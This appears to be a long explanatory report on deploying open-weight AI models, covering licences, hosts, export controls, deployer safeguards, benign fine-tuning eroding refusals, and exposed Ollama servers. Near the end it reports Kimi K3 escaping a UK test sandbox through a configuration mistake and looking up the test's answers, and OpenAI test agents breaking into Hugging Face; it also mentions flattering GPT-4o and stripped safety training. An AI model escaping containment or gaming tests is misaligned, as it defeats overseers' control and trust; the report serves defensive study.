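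Developers publish weights for different reasons, and those reasons may help an institution judge how long each developer will continue. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Alibaba closed its Qwen 3.6 flagship for business reasons, since a closed model can attract customers to its large cloud business. Open releases bring Chinese start-ups attention from investors and recruits. These start-ups also have too few chips to serve every user while training the next model, and they might share less once they have more. Nvidia has a more durable reason because, as Zhou (2026) points out in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, other people's use of open models increases demand for its chips.

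The Chinese government could also stop the releases. Webster argues that officials evidently considered DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 an acceptable risk, and that they would probably intervene only if a security danger they couldn't reduce outweighed the economic and reputational benefits. A major cyberattack or a laboratory demonstration of an AI-designed pathogen might change their minds. Since Chinese models are about six months behind American ones, officials may expect to see such dangers in the United States first and have time to respond.

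Lin and colleagues, who built Project Greenhouse's search models, warn that an institution that keeps fine-tuning other developers' models could reach a "dead end" if new releases stop or become unsuitable. It could continue training the last model it had, but it could not rebuild that model with different data or another architecture without the developer's unpublished data and methods.

How soon this matters depends on the work. If all open releases stopped today, with the best open model four months behind the best closed one, the gap would grow to sixteen months in a year, assuming closed models kept improving at the same pace. The hospital could probably keep its current model, since next year's letters should be no harder to summarise. A software company whose competitors give agents week-long tasks could be at a disadvantage within months.

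An institution can also escape dependence more easily if it needs a supplier only once. Lin and colleagues suggest asking whether a project needs continued access to an outside model or only a fixed set of its outputs. Emory's researchers needed GPT-4o to label 2,000 scan reports, and the small model they trained on those labels would keep working if OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. An institution that planned to relabel its data every month would still depend on the model that produces the labels.

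### What the licences allow

Anyone can download the models in the table below, but the conditions for using them differ. The table follows a comparison by Lambert.

| Model | Licence | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's models, GLM-5.2 | MIT | Keep the licence notice |
| gpt-oss, Gemma 4, many Qwen models | Apache 2.0 | Keep the licence notice |
| Kimi K3 | Custom | Companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement above $20 million in revenue; very large products must display the model's name |
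| Muse Spark Open | Custom | Companies that sell access need a separate agreement above $20 million; users must follow Meta's acceptable-use policy and display "Built with Muse" |
| MiniMax M3 | Custom | Separate agreement above $20 million a year; acceptable-use policy |
| GLM-5.3 | Custom | Security review above $10 billion |

The MIT and Apache licences let an institution use, change, sell and share a model with very few conditions. Apache's copyright licence is perpetual and irrevocable for anyone who follows its terms, so a developer can't take back an old version by putting stricter terms on the next one.

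The custom licences affect different institutions. The hospital does not sell access to models, so it can run Kimi K3 for its letters without an agreement. MiniMax M3's limit appears to apply even to institutions that don't sell access, so a hospital with more than $20 million in revenue should ask whether the limit counts all its revenue or only revenue from products that use the model. GLM-5.3's threshold is so high that few hospitals would reach it, but AT&T would.

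Kimi K3's terms can still affect the hospital through its host. Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants* reported that Moonshot has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for as much as 30% of the revenue from K3 on their platforms, but that talks were at an early stage and no agreement had been reached. A host that needs $10 per million tokens to cover its costs and profit would have to charge $14.29 if it gave Moonshot 30%.

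These terms matter to most K3 users because analysts expect few of them to run such a large model on their own machines, Outlook Business reports. Alibaba also sought a share of hosts' revenue for Qwen3.8-Max (Webster), and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that the model's weights came with a custom licence.

Terms can change from one version to the next. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 in 2025 added only one condition to the MIT licence, that the largest products display the model's name (Willison (2026)). Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence in June 2026 and added the security review with GLM-5.3 two months later. Google's terms for the first three generations of Gemma allowed it to restrict use remotely, but it released Gemma 4 under the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Even under the earlier terms, Google couldn't switch off a Gemma model on a disconnected server, although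 an institution that ignored a restriction might be breaking the licence.

An institution should save a copy of the licence with the weights and read the new terms before each upgrade. Lambert says that courts have not tested many of these conditions. Before building on Ergo, an institution should check whether the model's licence allows other cloud companies to host it, sets a revenue limit or restricts the sharing of fine-tuned copies. If other companies couldn't host Ergo, customers would have to choose between Amazon and their own servers.

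### Hosts, prices and routers

In July, before its price rise, DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million output tokens for DeepSeek V4, compared with $4.40 for GLM-5.2, $15 for Kimi K3 and $50 for Fable, according to Fortune (2026). The August increase would multiply V4's price by 2.3 to 4.6, bringing it to between $2 and $4. That would still be at most about a twelfth of Fable's price, but a customer who had budgeted for the old price would have to pay several times as much.

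DeepSeek's MIT licence allows other hosts to run the model without asking permission and to charge less than DeepSeek does. But it doesn't guarantee that anyone can match DeepSeek's old price, which the company may have kept low to win customers. Competition can stop DeepSeek from charging far more than the model costs to run, but it can't make hosts sell at a loss. Patience argues that open-weight models can also limit what closed developers charge, even without winning much of the market.

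An institution can change models without changing hosts. A hospital that replaces Claude on Amazon Bedrock with gpt-oss on Bedrock no longer depends on Anthropic, but it depends on Amazon as much as before. Many hosts also concentrate on popular models (on AI Ping, five model families received 87% of requests), so an institution that chooses an unusual one may find only one company willing to run it.

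Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Chinese companies give weights away so they can sell the technology around them, much as Huawei did with telecommunications networks. This is a concern for a country that buys Chinese cloud services because it already uses Qwen, but much less of one for a hospital that runs Qwen with vLLM on its own Nvidia chips, since the hospital buys nothing from Alibaba.

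Developers use the gateway OpenRouter largely to avoid relying on one model supplier. Mozilla notes that Stripe agreed on 19 August to buy it. Developers had no say in the sale, and Stripe, as the new owner, could change the gateway's fees, data terms or default choice of hosts. A company that uses OpenRouter and also takes payments through Stripe would depend on Stripe for two essential services.

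Larger companies are building their own routers. Google's new Gemini agent picks a model for each job, currently either Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, and Microsoft has released a small model that routes requests. Patience thinks the company that chooses the model will control the relationship with the customer.

A gateway is still easier to replace than a model if the institution keeps the routing rules, test cases and logs on its own systems and has a direct account with at least one host. If the gateway's terms become unacceptable, staff can then redirect requests without rebuilding the rules from memory.

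### Chips

Nearly all the large models in this comparison need advanced chips, and the US government restricts who can buy them. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that the government issued rules on 16 November requiring extra licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A Brazilian university could download Kimi K3 freely but then have to wait for the chips needed to run it. An institution running a small model on an ordinary GPU may not be affected by the rules.

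The same rules require overseas data centres to identify their end users if they serve companies in China, Russia and some other countries. Eight days later, the US government added a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies linked to the computing provider Megaspeed to the Entity List, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). US suppliers now need a licence to sell these companies advanced AI chips.

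Measures like these don't affect weights Alibaba has already published or chips an institution has already installed. But they could slow the training of the next Qwen model, so a German hospital that uses Qwen has reason to follow American chip policy. A chip shortage could reduce open releases by making it harder for Chinese start-ups to train new models. It could also encourage releases, since difficulty serving customers themselves is one of the start-ups' reasons for publishing weights.

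### What a government can still restrict

The June order worked within hours because Anthropic controlled access to Fable 5. Khawam writes that once a developer publishes weights, it loses control of them, and export controls can work only at the right "chokepoints". No company can recall the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded. A government can still tell institutions not to use those copies, or put pressure on hosts, software sellers and the developer's suppliers.

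The United States considered several such measures in 2026. The table gives their status in the latest account of each, mostly from October.

| Measure | Effect on an institution that has the weights | Status |
|---|---|---|
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies would have to remove covered Chinese models and stop buying software that relies on them | Bill introduced on 1 October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | The Defense Department could not buy or use models from ten named Chinese companies, among others | Proposal |
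| Adding a developer to the Entity List | None directly; US companies would need licences to sell to the developer | A government panel approved adding DeepSeek in 2025, but the administration held off |
| Emergency economic powers | Could restrict commercial dealings involving Chinese models | Officials discussed it |
| Bans on particular models | Would depend on the wording | The White House reportedly preferred this to a general ban |

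The information on the two bills comes from Zhou. Stan (2026), citing Reuters, reports the delay over DeepSeek in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. Just Security lists the emergency powers among several proposals, along with disclosure requirements and warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites *The New York Times* for the White House's preference.

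In July the administration defended open-weight models in general while accusing Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's technology, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In a letter, a group of 179 AI companies urged officials not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them (Just Security). The Decoder notes that most of the large companies backing the letter had a commercial interest in open models. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. The company replied that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (Anthropic).

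By mid-October the government had not broadly banned Chinese models from the American commercial market (Zhou), so a private US hospital could still use Kimi K3. Under the China FIREWALL Act, a federal veterans' hospital would have to remove it, even from a server with no internet connection. A software company that built its product on Kimi could no longer sell it to the veterans' hospital. Zhou expects even narrow rules could discourage companies with government customers from using Chinese models at all.

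The Senate proposal also covers "derivative models", those derived substantially from a restricted model by fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging. It would probably apply to Cursor's Composer 2, which Cursor built on Kimi K2.5. Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for Inkling, its open-weight model (Fortune). That may not make Inkling "substantially" derived from Kimi, but a defence contractor would want to know whether it does before choosing Inkling. Any institution that trains models should record which base model and which teacher model it used.

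Open weights give no special protection against an institution's own government. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's closed models in February (Kahn), and a similar order could cover an open model. A public hospital would obey either order, even though its copy of an open model would still run.

Open weights protect much better against a foreign government. A Dutch university that runs Kimi K3 on its own machines doesn't need permission from the US or Chinese government to keep using it, and neither could easily stop it. If the university had used Fable 5, a closed American model, it would have lost access in June because of an order from a government it has no influence over.

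### Public models and what they cost

Fully open models partly solve the problem of developers who stop publishing. A Swiss consortium trained Apertus on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code (Mozilla). If the consortium lost its funding, another group could continue from the published materials. That group could also remove data it had no right to use and retrain the model, which an institution can't do with Kimi or Ergo.

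Lin and colleagues distinguish this openness from sovereignty, by which they mean control over the things a model depends on. A hospital can read Apertus's training code, but it doesn't have the computers or staff to repeat the training, so it would depend on the Swiss consortium or another public body for the next version.

A rough calculation shows the size of the task. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Suppose a consortium trains a 70-billion-parameter model, about the size of Apertus, on 15 trillion tokens:

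6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

If each GPU completes 400 trillion useful operations a second, the run takes about 4.4 million GPU-hours. At $2.50 an hour, the price per GPU of the rented server in the earlier example, that comes to about $11 million. The estimate leaves out staff, data preparation, failed runs and later training, so the whole project would cost considerably more. The project would produce only one version of the model, so the consortium would have to spend the money again to keep up.

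At about $11 million, the training run costs far more than one hospital could afford, but a government could pay for it. Germany's estimated hardware cost for KIPITZ is €40 million, roughly four times as much. If ten countries shared the training run, each would pay about $1.1 million.

Users of such a model also pay more to run it, because Apertus 70B uses all its parameters for every token. At four bits per parameter, its weights take up about 35 GB and fit on one 80 GB GPU, but that GPU would produce text more slowly than with gpt-oss-120b.

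A public project is also unlikely to match the strongest commercial models in every area. Lin and colleagues limit Project Greenhouse to search because they consider it unrealistic to compete with industry on general reasoning, programming and drug discovery all at once. They expect early systems to combine closed and open models, for example with a closed model that plans the work and sends the searches to fully open ones. Similarly, the hospital could use a stronger model for long cancer histories while testing Apertus on its letters and keeping it ready as a fallback.

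## Which safeguards must the deployer supply?

A developer that hosts its own model can keep correcting it after release. In April 2025, outside testers found that after an update, OpenAI's GPT-4o was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering that model, but it couldn't change or remove the copies people already have.

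*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists the controls that a developer has over a model it hosts but not over downloaded copies. The table compares these controls with what a third-party host can do and what a self-hosting institution must do.

| Control | Developer that hosts its own model | Third-party host of an open-weight model | Self-hosting institution |
|---|---|---|---|
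| Monitor use | Can look for suspicious patterns across all its customers | Can watch only its own customers | Has to keep and read its own logs |
| Limit or revoke access | Can cap requests and close accounts | Can do the same on its own service | Has to manage its users' accounts and set its own caps |
| Update filters | Can protect every customer with one change | Can do so if it runs filters at all | Has to install, test and update filters |
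| Investigate abuse | Can compare cases from many customers | Can examine its own records | Has to reconstruct events from its own logs |
| Retire the model | Can withdraw it or restore an earlier version for everyone | Can drop it from its own service | Can replace only its own copy |

A third-party host could do everything in its column, but it might not. The hospital should ask which filters the host runs, who reviews the alerts and how soon the host would report a problem.

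A hospital that hosts its own model also no longer benefits from what the developer learns from other customers' incidents. If someone finds a new way around the safeguards on a model the developer hosts, the developer may notice it in one customer's traffic and block it for everyone. The hospital would have to discover the same trick in its own logs or read about it.

### What stays in the weights

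A downloaded model keeps the behaviour its developer trained into it, such as refusing to help with a crime. It also lacks any knowledge that the developer kept out of its training. The download does not include the other safeguards on the developer's computers, such as filters, the hidden system prompt, checks on who is using the model and any watermark that the host's software added to the output. For example, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that some requests to Fable 5, including ones about cybersecurity and biology, are diverted to Opus 4.8. A copy of Fable 5's weights would not include the rule that diverts them.

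Some developers publish their weights with a guard model, a separate model that screens prompts and answers. The deployer has to install it and can switch it off. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, still consider guard models useful against accidents and unskilled attackers. The framework is a joint project of Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation.

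A model's trained refusals can be weak even before anyone changes its weights. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks as an agent. An institution should therefore test how a model responds to harmful requests, even if it plans to use the model without modifying it.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open-weight Llama 2 7B on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions with good answers. Neither collection was meant to teach harm, but both models gave more harmful responses afterwards, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports similar damage to Llama 2 and Mistral 7B after training on school mathematics, code, and classifying short texts as positive or negative.

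The most detailed evidence comes from *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026). Cao, Lyu and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using only harmless data. They sent each version 288 harmful requests and had two other language models judge the answers. For the models trained with LoRA, the judges agreed 98.7% of the time on whether an answer gave the harmful help requested. In 84 of the 138 versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points.

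The table shows that share for four of the models. Each LoRA run used 1,600 examples, about as many as a hospital might collect.

| Model | Original | LoRA on mathematics or medical exam questions | LoRA on general or coding instructions | Full fine-tuning on general or coding instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 0.3–1.4% | 34.0–59.0% | 53.5–84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 1.4–3.8% | 23.3–33.7% | 40.6–70.8% |
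| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 21.9–28.1% | 46.2–91.7% | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 0.3–1.0% | 13.2–21.9% | – |

Training on exam-style questions was mostly safe, but school mathematics raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in another model, OLMo-2-13B. Results also varied by chance. When Cao and colleagues repeated a run with the same model and data but a different random starting point, the results differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

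The subject of the training data also doesn't reliably predict how safe the adapted model will be. Cao and colleagues found that training on medical exam questions did little damage to safety, but some published medical models are less safe than the general models they came from. On *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical conversations in which a higher score is safer, Qwen3-8B scored 5.60 and a medical model built on it scored 4.50. At 32 billion parameters, the score fell from 6.40 to 4.85. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found mixed results across medical model families. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base models, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. One suggested explanation for the lower safety is that training on clinical questions rewards a model for doing what it is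 asked.

Screening the training data for harmful content doesn't solve the problem, because harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier work in which only 100 harmless examples did so severely. Another earlier study, summarised in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to do the most damage. A hospital that trains a model to write bulleted summaries may therefore face a higher risk.

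Cao and colleagues also looked at what changes inside the models. They used a probe, a simple formula that takes the numbers inside a model as it processes a request and calculates a score. They fitted probes to each original model so that harmful requests scored high and harmless ones low, then applied the same probes to the fine-tuned versions at two points:

- At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before in all 138 versions.
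- At the last token before the answer begins, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38% of the original separation, because the scores of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless ones.

The fine-tuned models therefore still contain the information that a request is harmful, but that information leads to a refusal less often. *Unforgotten Safety* treats the damage as a kind of forgetting and adapts methods that help models retain old skills during new training. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that such methods should focus on preserving the link between that information and refusal. In principle, a self-hosting institution could also use a probe as an extra check for harmful requests, which a customer of a hosted model can't do without access to the model's internal numbers. The probes performed worse on requests from unfamiliar sources, so the institution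 would first have to test one on its own users' requests.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) describes one training method meant to prevent the damage by preserving the internal patterns behind refusals. After ordinary LoRA training on harmless data from one field, Gemma-2-2B refused only 60.5% to 65.5% of harmful requests. The new method kept refusal rates high in all three fields tested, but results on the task itself were slightly worse.

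### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also try to keep a dangerous skill out of the weights before publishing them. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

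Moonshot measured the effect on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
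|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it reversed only about a sixth of the 57-point gain over Kimi K3 that the new training would otherwise have produced. Most of the skill presumably comes from programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

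Moonshot's stated principle is that open weights should not extend the limit of what any available model can do in cyberattacks. It doesn't argue that 81% is harmless, but says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This principle allows open models to become more dangerous as long as closed models do so first.

The removal also came late in the model's development. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so Moonshot could filter only the data it added after K3. Tse and colleagues report that models resist harmful fine-tuning much better when developers filter the data before training begins. Even then, someone can supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool. Casper and colleagues add that filtering seems to work for whole fields of scientific knowledge, such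 as that relevant to biological weapons, but not for general behaviour such as refusing requests. It is still unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills.

This safeguard appeals to deployers because it needs no maintenance and nobody can switch it off with a setting. But it addresses only the danger the developer had in mind. Removing hacking material from Kimi, for example, does not stop it from inventing a drug dose.

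### What developers document

An institution can do less testing if the developer has described its own tests properly. Most developers publish a model card, a page that describes the model, alongside the weights. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card, 376 had some safety-specific information and 106 had an acceptable-use policy.

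The figure of 376 makes the cards look better than they are. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often consist of general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content". They rarely describe how the developer tested the model, which failures it saw or what kinds of conversation made the safeguards fail. A hospital therefore can't repeat the tests or judge whether they cover patients' questions. It also can't assume that a popular model has a better card, because the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much the cards covered safety and other governance topics.

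Cards also tend to leave out where a model's behaviour came from. A distilled model may inherit its refusals, and perhaps their weaknesses, from its teacher model. Casper and colleagues note that cards often omit how much training data the developer filtered out, which makes it hard to tell why filtering worked for one model and failed for another. Developers' wider safety reporting is uneven too. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that Meta published its most advanced open-weight models that year without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

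Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would list a model's ancestors, explain how the developer trained the model to refuse requests, and report tests that others can repeat. The hospital could write a similar card for each model it tunes. The card would help other hospitals that want to reuse the model, and the hospital's own staff after the person who trained it has left.

Even a perfect card describes only the model the developer tested. Toh and Jain argue that a safety test of a published model doesn't carry over to modified versions. Cao and colleagues' results support this, since a hospital would learn almost nothing from Llama-3.1-8B's original score of 0.7% about a version that complies with a third of harmful requests.

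### The life of one tuned model

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B on 1,600 questions answered by nurses, so that patients can ask about their letters. This assistant needs more safeguards than the letter summariser because any patient with an account can type anything into it.

The hospital should first decide who is responsible for the assistant. According to TechInformed, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to settle this before they connect an AI agent to real data. They should name who owns the system, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. One person may do several of these jobs, but if the assistant answers patients at night, someone has to be available then to switch it off.

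Staff then test the original model before adopting it. They need some harmful requests that it should refuse and some alarming but legitimate ones that it should answer, such as what to do after accidentally taking a double dose. If a patient mentions suicide, the model should help them reach a crisis service, not simply refuse or give harmful information. The tests should include whole conversations as well as single questions, since three medical models in *JMedEthicBench* scored below 4.0 by the third turn.

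After training, staff repeat the tests on the exact adapter they intend to use. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the original Llama complied with 2 of the 288 harmful requests, and the versions trained with LoRA on general or coding instructions complied with 98 to 170. The hospital's questions and answers probably resemble general instructions more than exam questions, so the hospital should prepare for a similar result. It should also run each test several times, because *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that fine-tuning makes safety test results less consistent.

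*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes the choice at this point as deploying, blocking or patching the model. Organisations that reuse someone else's tuned model often have to choose without knowing how it was made. The hospital knows how it trained its own model, so it can retrain it with a method that preserves refusals or add examples of good refusals to the data. Training for less time may help only a little, because in the runs that ended with weakened refusals, compliance rose by 9 of its eventual 22 points in the first eighth of training. If none of these changes works, the hospital can use the original model with careful instructions and retrieval.

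The hospital has to repeat the tests whenever something important changes. Tse and colleagues ask developers to retest after changes to the training data, the training method, the model's design or its tools. A deployer should also retest after changes to the quantization, the system prompt, the chat format or the software that runs the model. Even retraining on the same data can produce a much less safe adapter.

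A filter, such as a guard model, adds a second layer of protection. Suppose patients ask 20,000 questions a month, 20 of them harmful, and the tuned model would comply with 34% of the harmful ones, or about seven. If a guard model catches 90% of harmful requests, whether or not the assistant would have refused them, the tuned model will comply with fewer than one a month. If the guard model also wrongly flags 1% of harmless questions, it will interrupt about 200 patients a month, and fewer than one alert in ten will involve a harmful request. The hospital needs someone to review the alerts and should show flagged patients a phone number instead of an error message.

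The assistant's log should record the details the hospital already logs for its letters, plus which account sent each question and the filter's result. The hospital can then block an account that keeps trying to get around the filter, or cap the number of questions per day.

Limits on tools and permissions protect patients even when the model and the filter both fail. The assistant should be able to read only the logged-in patient's letters, and software outside the model has to enforce this. It doesn't need to search the web, send messages or change records. Kimi K3 shows the danger of relying on an imperfect barrier. During a UK cybersecurity test, it used a configuration mistake to get from its closed test environment to the internet, according to OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026). It then looked for the test's answers online (Constantin). Nobody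 was harmed, but an agent with access to patients' records could have done far more damage.

If a nurse reports a dangerous answer, the person in charge can stop the assistant or switch it back to the last approved version. Staff then save the relevant records, search for similar answers, contact the patients who received them and add the question to the test set. They should practise these steps once before launch, because no outside developer will carry them out for them.

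Eventually the hospital has to replace the model. If Meta found a serious flaw in Llama-3.1-8B and published a corrected version, the hospital's copy would not change. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a popular base model can spread to many applications and remain wherever deployers don't update. The owner needs to follow the developer's notices and set a date for reviewing the model even if no notice arrives. The new version has to go through the same training and tests. The hospital should keep the old version only while it might need to switch back, and should not keep it if it is dangerous.

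### Who should hold the controls?

These safeguards depend on a deployer that wants them and knows how to run them. A hospital may lack the skill, but it can hire help or use a hosted service. A criminal group will remove the safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2 70B for less than $200. Once someone shares a model altered this way, criminals can download it without doing any training themselves. The disagreement about open weights is mostly over whether this danger justifies keeping the strongest models under central control.

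The best-known statement in favour of open weights is an industry letter of 24 July 2026, reproduced in full in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the original developer can't control them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that many outside researchers can find and fix flaws that a single company would miss. They also say that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure".

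Anthropic was the only leading developer that declined to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days after the letter's date. He agrees that open weights widen access, increase competition in some uses and give customers more control, and he calls models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" (Anthropic). He opposes banning US businesses from using open-weight models, since the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

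The main disagreement is about who gains more from wide access. The signatories expect defenders to gain more, while Amodei thinks it at least as likely that attackers will. His example is biology, where someone might use a model to make a dangerous virus quickly, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Defenders are in a better position in software, because they can use the same model to find a flaw and fix it. The answer may differ between fields. Amodei says testing before release should settle such questions. Tests can measure what a model can do, but they can't show how quickly hospitals will install software fixes.

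The evidence on how dangerous open models already are is mixed. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of attack on any of 41 tasks in the ExploitBench test, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20. But Moonshot's own scores suggest that K3.1 Pro is much better at such work than K3. The UK's AI Security Institute describes the growing cyber skills of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" (The Decoder).

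Supporters of open weights can reply that hosted safeguards fail too. Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed a closed model's protections through its developer's own fine-tuning service. In summer 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Weeks later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about the cyber skills of open-weight models. Hosting a model evidently doesn't make it safe, but it does let the developer respond, as Anthropic did when it added a classifier to Fable 5. The developer has to notice the problem first, and customers have to trust it to fix problems they can't inspect.

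Restricting access hurts defenders too. joshuasaxe181906 argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers can now use GLM-5.2 to secretly run hacking agents nearly as good as the best available, while most defenders can't use Anthropic's stronger Mythos. This is an argument against publishing such weights and against withholding the best closed models from the people who protect hospitals and power stations.

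Several proposals fall between fully open and fully closed release. Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish a model's weights only if they have credible evidence that they can control its risks. Tse and colleagues sort releases into three zones. Developers may publish a model in the green zone if the risk would remain acceptable even after someone removed its safeguards. In the yellow zone they release it in stages or only to approved users, and in the red zone they hold it back. Their example of a staged release is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai first let selected security partners test. Z.ai then widened access and published the weights once it had finished its safety tests. noze's *GLM-5.3* gives the publication date as 25 August, only 11 days after Z.ai's statement about the release. Such a delay gives defenders some time to prepare, but once the weights are public, Z.ai has no more control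 over them than if it had published them on the first day.

A developer's caution also achieves little if a competitor publishes a similar model, as Özcan and colleagues point out. Toh and Jain would therefore have regulators or an independent body decide who may use which models:

| Tier | Intended for | Access |
|---|---|---|
| AI for learning | Students, teachers and the public | Open weights, with no registration |
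| AI for exploration | Researchers, developers and businesses | Open or restricted weights, with more checks on users as capability rises |
| Frontier AI | Approved organisations with a legitimate need | No public download; the operator records all use and can revoke access |

A model's tier would depend on the highest of four ratings: its capability, how independently it acts, the consequences of errors in its field, and its purpose and safety record. Toh and Jain don't claim that this scheme would end misuse. It would need wide international agreement, because a single country that allowed free downloads could supply everyone else.

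Such a scheme would probably not affect the hospital's small letter model. If regulators put Kimi K3.1 Pro in the top tier, the hospital could use future models of that strength only through an approved host. The host would take over much of the monitoring, filtering and updating, but it could also withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June.

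## What new security risks does running a model bring?

An institution that runs its own model has to protect the server, the software around the model and the model file. An intruder on the server can use the institution's GPUs or search for passwords. Malicious gateway software can steal the keys to every AI service the institution uses. A bad model file can run hostile code when it loads, or make the model misbehave in situations nobody tested. A hosted service has the same weak points, but the provider's staff protect them.

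### What reaches an exposed server

Many people run open-weight models with Ollama, a free program that downloads models and passes requests to them. Ollama doesn't require a password. By default this does little harm, because Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. But if someone opens it to the internet, anyone who finds it can use its models, delete them or add new ones.

In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) measured how often strangers try this. They built decoys that responded like Ollama servers but had no model behind them. The decoys copied Ollama's error messages and delays, including almost a minute to "load" a new model. A simple version gave fixed replies, while a more elaborate one remembered each visitor's earlier requests and could do basic sums. The researchers ran one of each in a commercial cloud in Frankfurt and one of each on a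 university network, for 84 days from 29 June 2026. They didn't advertise the decoys, which had no legitimate users.

The four decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses.

| Purpose of the request | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Find out which models or software version the server has | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| Send text to a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| Download, create, upload or delete a model | 3,983 | 1.4% |

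The total number of requests is a poor measure of the number of attackers. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, more than a fifth of all the traffic, while a typical address sent two or three requests to a decoy. Much of the scanning was automatic, and some of it probably came from researchers and from search engines that index internet-connected machines. Most of the prompts were simple tests, such as multiplying 7 by 8, and only 19 were attempts to get dangerous help.

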